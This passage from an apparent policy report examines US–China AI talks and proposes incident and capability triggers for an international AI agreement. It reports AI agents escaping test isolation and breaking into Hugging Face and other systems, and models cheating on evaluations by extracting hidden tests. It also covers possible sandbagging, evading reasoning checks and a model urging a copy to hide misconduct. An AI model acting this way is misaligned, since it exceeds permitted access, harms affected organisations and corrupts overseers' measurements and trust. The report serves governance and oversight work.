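The governments had not settled the details of the incident channel by the day of the leaders' meeting, but Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* expected them to do so within days. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a separate round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether that round took place or settled anything about the channel.

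For now, frequent summits partly make up for the lack of a convening clause. Shenzhen was the two presidents' third meeting of 2026, and they expected a fourth in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. About four months passed between the first and second meetings, and eight weeks between the second and third. A government facing an urgent AI incident early in such a gap would have to wait or persuade the other side to make time. The September terms do not require the leaders to meet as often in later years.

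### Keeping the channel open in a wider dispute

The US-China AI dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the September talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. This arrangement is practical because these officials already meet regularly and report to their presidents.

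It also exposes the dialogue to disputes about tariffs and computer chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The two governments also had to decide the future of their tariff truce. If the trade talks collapsed, either side could stop discussing AI as well, perhaps to apply pressure.

China suspended a crisis hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, when an unexplained cyberattack would be especially dangerous. The parties could promise to keep the channel open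 during disputes on other subjects. This would be hard to enforce, but a government that broke the promise would at least have to justify doing so.

Military officials are working on a separate system. A new US–Chinese working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, UA.News reported. If an AI agent entered a military network, the incident could fall under this system, the AI channel or both. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two governments would need a rule for passing such news to their leaders, whichever office received it first.

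### Wider agreements and the United Nations

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to another Council of Europe notice (2026).

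The treaty still has no parties to convene. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member.

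The Framework Convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification on 10 January, for example, would bring it into force on 1 May. An AI agreement intended for emergencies would do better to follow the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect about a month after its adoption. China, which matters greatly in an AI emergency, is also not among the Framework Convention's signatories in the Dutch database.

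The United Nations has a wider membership. Its General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel by resolution, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) note in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. In their report, written for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a governance system centred on the UN. They argue that single countries or regions cannot contain AI risks with their own rules because the risks cross borders, and that competing national and regional systems have fragmented global governance.

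Xinhua reported on 28 September that China's government also wants the UN to have the central role but is willing to keep talking to the United States directly. Trump told the APEC summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A proposal to let a UN body call emergency sessions and restrict developers would therefore probably fail, at least under his administration. A less ambitious proposal would ask the scientific panel for a quick, public assessment of an incident. The panel could give governments a shared account of the facts and leave the decisions to them, much as WHO's Emergency Committee advises on outbreaks.

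### The case for starting with notification

Supporters of a modest US–China channel mainly argue that it is what the two governments can accept. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. McGuire still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

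Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic first goal was a conversation about risks. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought later agreements could build on even a small one. On this view, officials who have exchanged information about minor incidents will know whom to call about a major one, and each government will have some experience of how truthful the other's messages are.

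Even a modest channel requires domestic preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to oblige its own leading AI developers to tell it about serious incidents. The two sides would then need a common threshold for alerting each other, and probably technical staff to deal with the reports. Experts already differ on that threshold. Triolo gave the example of an AI agent entering websites without permission, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm.

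Triolo also thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well the governments protected sensitive information. A detailed alert could reveal a weakness in a company's software that the recipient might exploit. If governments send only vague alerts to avoid this, the recipient will learn that something has gone wrong but not how to protect itself. An agreement could ask for a short first alert with the time, the type of system and the networks at risk, and leave technical details for a later meeting.

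### The case for a body that can decide

A channel for warning governments about a dangerous model cannot stop a company from training one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly concerned with preventing such training. It argues that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable.

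They think no country can solve the problem by stopping alone. They estimate that a pause by the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last until the next competitor caught up, probably a couple of years later. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition of as many countries as possible.

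The proposal limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

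An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in such changes, because this makes the agreement more responsive. An earlier draft treaty from 2023 also proposed a cap on computing power, and its Article 4 required emergency response plans. Such plans help governments prepare, but changing the rules jointly still requires a body with the power to do so.

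Two members can meet more easily than 193, but any rule that requires both to agree gives each a veto. Other countries would also have to accept limits set by two governments. Adding members to the Council would partly address that problem but make quick decisions harder.

If the Council cannot agree, the proposal's default reduces the damage, at least at first, because the prohibition stays in place and large training runs remain illegal. Under the September arrangement between the United States and China, by contrast, a company can keep training while the governments argue.

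The protection would weaken over time, however. Scher and colleagues note that as algorithms and data improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models. Training runs just under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore become dangerous while a divided Council left the limit unchanged. To prevent this, drafters could have the limit fall automatically at fixed intervals unless the Council voted to keep it.

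Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI abilities and of the American lead, and the risk that inspections would expose secrets. They suggest building up to it in stages and preparing the measures before leaders decide to act. An incident channel could be an early stage if its terms let the two governments add a right to meet, and later a power to decide, without negotiating a new agreement each time.

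## Using AI incidents as triggers

An AI agreement could let governments call an extraordinary session after an AI incident, much as the International Health Regulations let WHO declare an emergency after an outbreak. Drafters would first have to define which incidents count. Current laws mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm, so they might not cover events such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

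### Four choices in the definition

The most important choice is whether to convene a meeting only after confirmed harm or in response to a warning sign. Harm is easier to prove, and fewer governments will call the meeting an overreaction. But the harm may happen where the developer cannot see it. If someone steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, the developer may notice the theft but not what the thief does with the copy. By the time people are hurt, it may be too late to contain the model.

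Drafters also have to decide whether to judge each incident separately or combine related ones. One fake sexual image harms the person shown but does not justify a meeting of governments, while thousands an hour might. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's rules for financial firms, which require firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause. An AI agreement would need a similar rule on which incidents to combine and over what period.

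A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time, and they do so without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report near misses. Convening a session for every near miss would mean far too many meetings, so it makes sense to share a warning about most of them and reserve sessions for the gravest.

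Whether to include military systems is the hardest political choice. Governments will join more readily if the agreement excludes their armed forces, and some laws already have similar exclusions. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier models reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". But a full exclusion would also leave out a military AI agent that escaped into another country's civilian networks. Drafters could exclude the intended use of military systems but include accidents that affect another party's territory.

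### A framework with three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues, working with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the think tank The Future Society, designed a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
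2. Does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take model weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
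6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries?

The procedure has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated immediately, even without evidence of harm. Other incidents are normally escalated if they cross borders and cause severe harm. A revealing near miss leads to an alert, and so does an incident with cross-border relevance but less severe harm.

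The immediate trigger follows the health regulations, under which a single case of smallpox requires notification. Gomez and colleagues consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They left out intent, partly because assessors can rarely determine it early on. Omitting it would help a treaty body, since governments could meet about an attack before agreeing on whether it was deliberate.

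### The test on ten incidents

The procedure was tried on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. Details of the incidents, such as the number of countries affected, were then varied to see when the outcome changed.

| Incident | Outcome | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Met the immediate trigger |
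| Users of the AI system Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Severe only when combined |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe only when combined |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns using AI-made fake news | Escalate | A pattern across borders |
| A Russian-linked network fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | A pattern across borders |
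| Researchers reached an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
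| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The results suggest that the procedure can sort very different events, but are weak evidence that it sorts them correctly. The sample was only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. They also could not check their answers against an independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. They recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

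Two of the results depended heavily on judgement. The fake images and the psychological harm escalated because their combined severity was high enough, but neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores. A government that opposed a session could therefore argue that the threshold had not been met.

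"Loss of developer control" also needs a tighter definition than the summary of the criteria provides. The coding agent researched and attacked a person on its own initiative, but this led only to an alert. If a treaty made the same phrase an automatic trigger for a session, its parties would probably argue over what the phrase means the first time it might apply.

### Four faults in current rules

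Gomez and colleagues applied the test to the EU's AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026, and found four design faults that would cause authorities to miss incidents.

- The rules usually require confirmed harm, even for dangers such as stolen weights that call for action beforehand.
- They assess incidents individually, so many small harms never add up to a reportable one.
- Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer under time pressure cannot easily tell whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
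- They look for events with a beginning and an end, although some harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

The last fault also affects their own framework. Continuous harm in many countries always meets the cross-border criterion, so it would either trigger a permanent emergency or have to be ignored. They propose copying the method of banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in harm. This is sensible, but developers would need to measure the same harms in the same way over a long period, and they do not yet do so. Until they do, continuous harms are better suited to the regular sessions of an AI agreement.

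### What existing laws count as an incident

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The rights category can cover an event that physically harms no one, such as a leak of medical records, but only if the event actually infringes those obligations.

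The Act has two reporting routes. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), while developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the Article 73 reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, ten days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement.

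Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to reporting serious incidents involving their general-purpose models. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has also published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

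The Code comes closer to an early-warning trigger than the Act, because its five-day category includes stolen model weights without mentioning any later harm. But if the two define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. A company could therefore argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until one of the four outcomes follows. Near misses can lead a company to update its safety documents, but they do not start a reporting deadline.

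SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

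A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A single injury is enough to require a report when weights are stolen or control of a model is lost, and deception is the only category that requires no harm. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

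| Rule | First report due | Are stolen weights covered before anyone is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Named in the five-day category, but the Act's definition may exclude them |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | None set | Yes, with immediate escalation |

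China puts more emphasis on preparation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Guidelines issued that September divide incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover four phases of response: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

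Chinese regulators also acted on a warning in early 2026, when they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in state-owned companies and government agencies because of concerns about data security. One official body had warned that the agent might delete emails and important business data if it misunderstood an instruction. But the emergency guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures against catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous ability.

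### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes how AI agents in its internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and broke into other companies' systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. This is the company's own account, but outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check it.

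| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an unauthorised message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails | OpenAI's security leaders, who do not know about the message board |
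| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No person at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and announces its role | Everyone |

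OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, but about eight weeks after the first observations in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's own account, published in August while its review was still under way, suggests that information failed to reach the right people.

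Drafters will find it hard to define when a company "knows" about an incident. Under the Code, the five days run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If that was 20 July, the first report would have been due on 25 July. If the reporting period instead began when any safety or security employee first saw signs of a problem, it could have begun in late May, before the attack. This second rule would produce more reports about minor misbehaviour, but it would give companies a reason to pass warnings to management.

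It is also unclear whether either law required a report. The known damage was the theft of credentials and a limited amount of private data, which does not obviously amount to any of the AI Act's four outcomes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. Under SB 53, the breach could fit only the deception category, and OpenAI could argue that evading controls is different from deceiving the developer. Yet the company called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Gomez and colleagues' third criterion would probably cover it, if an escape from isolation counts as a loss of control.

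Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government would have been in the same position on 16 July, with good evidence of an AI attack but no developer to name. A treaty should let the affected government call a session at that point. If the request had to identify the model or its owner, the government would have to wait for the developer to come forward.

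### Two more cases of late disclosure

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest test. That interval includes any time before Anthropic noticed the problem, so it doesn't show how long the company knew about the problem before disclosing it.

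The Australian health portal that an OpenAI agent breached was part of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent gained access on 18 June, and the government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. If the Code's five-day limit had applied from the day of access, the report would have been due on 23 June. The right to call an emergency session is of little use to a government that does not know its systems have been breached. A duty to tell the affected state directly would address this better than a report to the developer's home government.

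### Certifying an incident when the developer knows first

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, but have the least institutional incentive to report it. A disclosure can bring lawsuits, new restrictions and lost customers. However, Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

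A legal duty to report addresses the incentive most directly, but someone has to check that companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on the media, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. The penalty is also small. It is at most $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The reports are exempt from public records law. California may pass them to the federal government but does not have to, and the law does not mention other countries.

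Confidentiality can still encourage reports, especially about near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers thresholds for mandatory reporting, voluntary channels, and anonymity for those who report. An AI agreement could require reports of serious incidents and also accept near-miss reports in confidence.

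Whistleblowers are most useful when employees understand a danger that their managers want to hide. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules do not cover disclosures to a foreign government or a treaty secretariat, so an AI agreement would need its parties to extend the protection to them. Whistleblower rules would probably have helped less with the early signs at OpenAI because, according to the company, the people who saw them did not realize they were important.

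Outside evaluators can recognise a pattern that staff have missed, and other governments give their findings more weight than a company's own. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, independently investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. They published their report on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI admitted its role. That is a reasonable time for a thorough inquiry but too long for certifying an emergency. Evaluators would need standing access to test records and security logs, and permission to alert the secretariat without the company's consent. They should also meet the Code's standard of independence, which rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

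None of these routes is reliable enough to use alone. An agreement could let a report from a developer, an affected state or an accredited evaluator start the process. A small expert panel would then have two or three days to confirm only that an AI system was probably involved and that the event fits the agreed definition. Questions of blame could wait for the session, when the developer's host government would be present to answer them.

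## Using jumps in AI capability as triggers

An AI agreement could also let governments meet when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, before anyone uses it to cause harm. In April 2026, for example, British government testers watched a model take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Governments could have met on that evidence to discuss who should have access to the model.

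A jump in capability is harder to certify than an incident, because a dangerous ability may appear only in tests, and the results depend on who runs them, with what software and for how long. The developer also controls access to the model.

### Five measures a clause could use

| Measure | Who holds the data | How noisy it is | How a developer could stay just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, and partly the owner of the data centre | The count is fairly exact, but it is a loose guide to ability | Train just under the limit, then improve the model in other ways |
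| Benchmark score | Whoever runs the test; the developer can run it privately first | One model's scores differed by 82 percentage points between setups | Submit results from a weak setup |
| Time horizon | An evaluator, if the developer grants access | Estimates for one model ran from 11 to over 270 hours | Benefit from scoring rules that count cheating as failure |
| Developer's declaration | The developer | It depends on judgement and often on secret data | Describe an estimate close to the threshold as "not yet" |
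| Outside evaluator's finding on a defined dangerous task | The evaluator | Low if one complete success is enough, though chance plays a part | Delay access, or supply an older version |

The computation used to train a model, which Scher and colleagues propose to cap, can give the earliest warning. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they know roughly how much computation a model will take before it exists.

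But a compute trigger can miss rapid progress. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. A trigger based on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it works on a task. Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which models evaluators must test than to deciding when governments must meet.

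### One model on both sides of a 24-hour trigger

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A clause could require a session when any model's horizon passes 24 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different figures because the model often cheated.

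In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the estimate pass 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
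| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Naming METR's standard method in the clause would solve only part of the problem, because the interval for that method still includes 24 hours. Neither interval in the table would trigger a session if the clause required the whole interval to be above 24 hours, but both would if it required a session unless the whole interval was below 24 hours. The drafter therefore has to decide both the threshold and what happens when the interval includes it.

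Under the standard method, a model that cheats on long tasks receives a lower horizon, even if it could have solved some of them without cheating. A developer close to the limit would then have little reason to correct the cheating before the test.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That was a reasonable way to assess risk, but a treaty that accepted the same reasoning would depend mainly on expert judgement and little on the 24-hour figure.

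On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Longer tasks may extend the range over which time horizons are meaningful, but humans must judge open-ended tasks, and a government could dispute their scores.

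Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate what AI can do outside tests. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of tasks models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a horizon trigger meant to detect automated AI research could produce false alarms.

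### A benchmark score that depends on the setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

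The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it acts. A trigger at 90% would have led to a session for all six Provider Adapter runs and for none of the Standard runs.

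Choosing one harness would not remove the problem, because scores also vary with reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. A developer that wanted to stay under a 50% trigger could report a medium-effort run. More reasoning did not always raise the score, since Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate a jump. Many news reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the gain was still about 55 points, so the improvement was large either way.

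A clause could specify the harness, effort and budget, or it could use the highest score that any accredited tester obtains. The highest score is probably better for a danger trigger, because an attacker would also look for the setup that works best. A secretariat could afford to repeat the tests, since the most expensive of ARC Prize's 12 runs cost just under $50,000. The parties would still need ARC Prize or another tester to keep the test games from developers, who could otherwise train their models on them.

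A benchmark trigger also stops being useful once models reach the top score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 100% on another test, ExploitBench, and acknowledges that such results are at the limit of what these evaluations can measure. A later model could be much more capable and score the same. A high score on a general test doesn't show that a model poses a particular danger, either. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

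### An attack that a model either completes or does not

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

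This result is easier to certify than a score or a horizon because the test logs show whether the model took over the network. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A trigger based on those tasks would require drafters to choose a threshold percentage, while one based on a complete attack would not. AISI also ran the test itself, so it did not have to rely on the developer's account of the result.

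Chance still affects the result. A model that completes the attack in 30% of attempts on average has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the clause should state how many attempts evaluators must make. It should also state the token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that results were still improving at that limit.

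The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A session called on this finding would have had to limit its discussion to the danger to small, weakly defended networks.

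A later version of Mythos Preview did considerably better in AISI's tests. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If a treaty required testing only before a new model's release, the improvement in Mythos Preview could have gone unnoticed. Developers should have to offer significant updates for testing too.

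Once several models can complete a task, its first completion can no longer serve as a trigger. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and defences. An agreement could list its dangerous tasks in an annex and let a technical committee add harder ones without amending the agreement each time.

Evaluators also need to be legally free to raise the alarm. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

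### Models that may underperform on purpose

A test can prove that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not that it is unable to. A model that fails may have had too little time or poor tools, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could also cause sandbagging by training a model to do badly on a known test.

Models increasingly show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and found the newer model better in some tests at evading checks on its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings from the company's safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He also worries that the model may have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in the biological tests, where some scores fell slightly. The lower scores could have other causes, and a model that recognises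 a test will not necessarily try to fail it.

METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how its evaluation worked. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model did things like try to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It would be more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

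A clause can allow for this uncertainty by treating successes and failures differently. One confirmed success on a dangerous task could lead to a session, but if the model failed, a government could still request one based on other evidence. Evaluators should also receive the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual restrictions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning and to what it called a "railfree" version.

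### What developers declare about their own models

An agreement can avoid some of these measurement problems if the trigger is a developer's own declaration that its model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, calls such thresholds High and Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity |
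| 1 September | Astra is its first model at that level |
| 3 September | It begins releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations |
| 17 November | It launches GPT-6.2 Astra, also at the Critical level for cybersecurity and its first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement |

OpenAI planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days of the September release. The November launch date comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

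If "cannot rule out" had been enough to trigger a session, governments would have had 27 days before the first release, compared with two days if the clause had required a definite declaration. Even 27 days would have been too short if the clause allowed 30 days to convene, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, unless the parties met before the deadline. The weaker wording would lead to more false alarms, but in this case the company confirmed the danger 25 days after the earlier statement.

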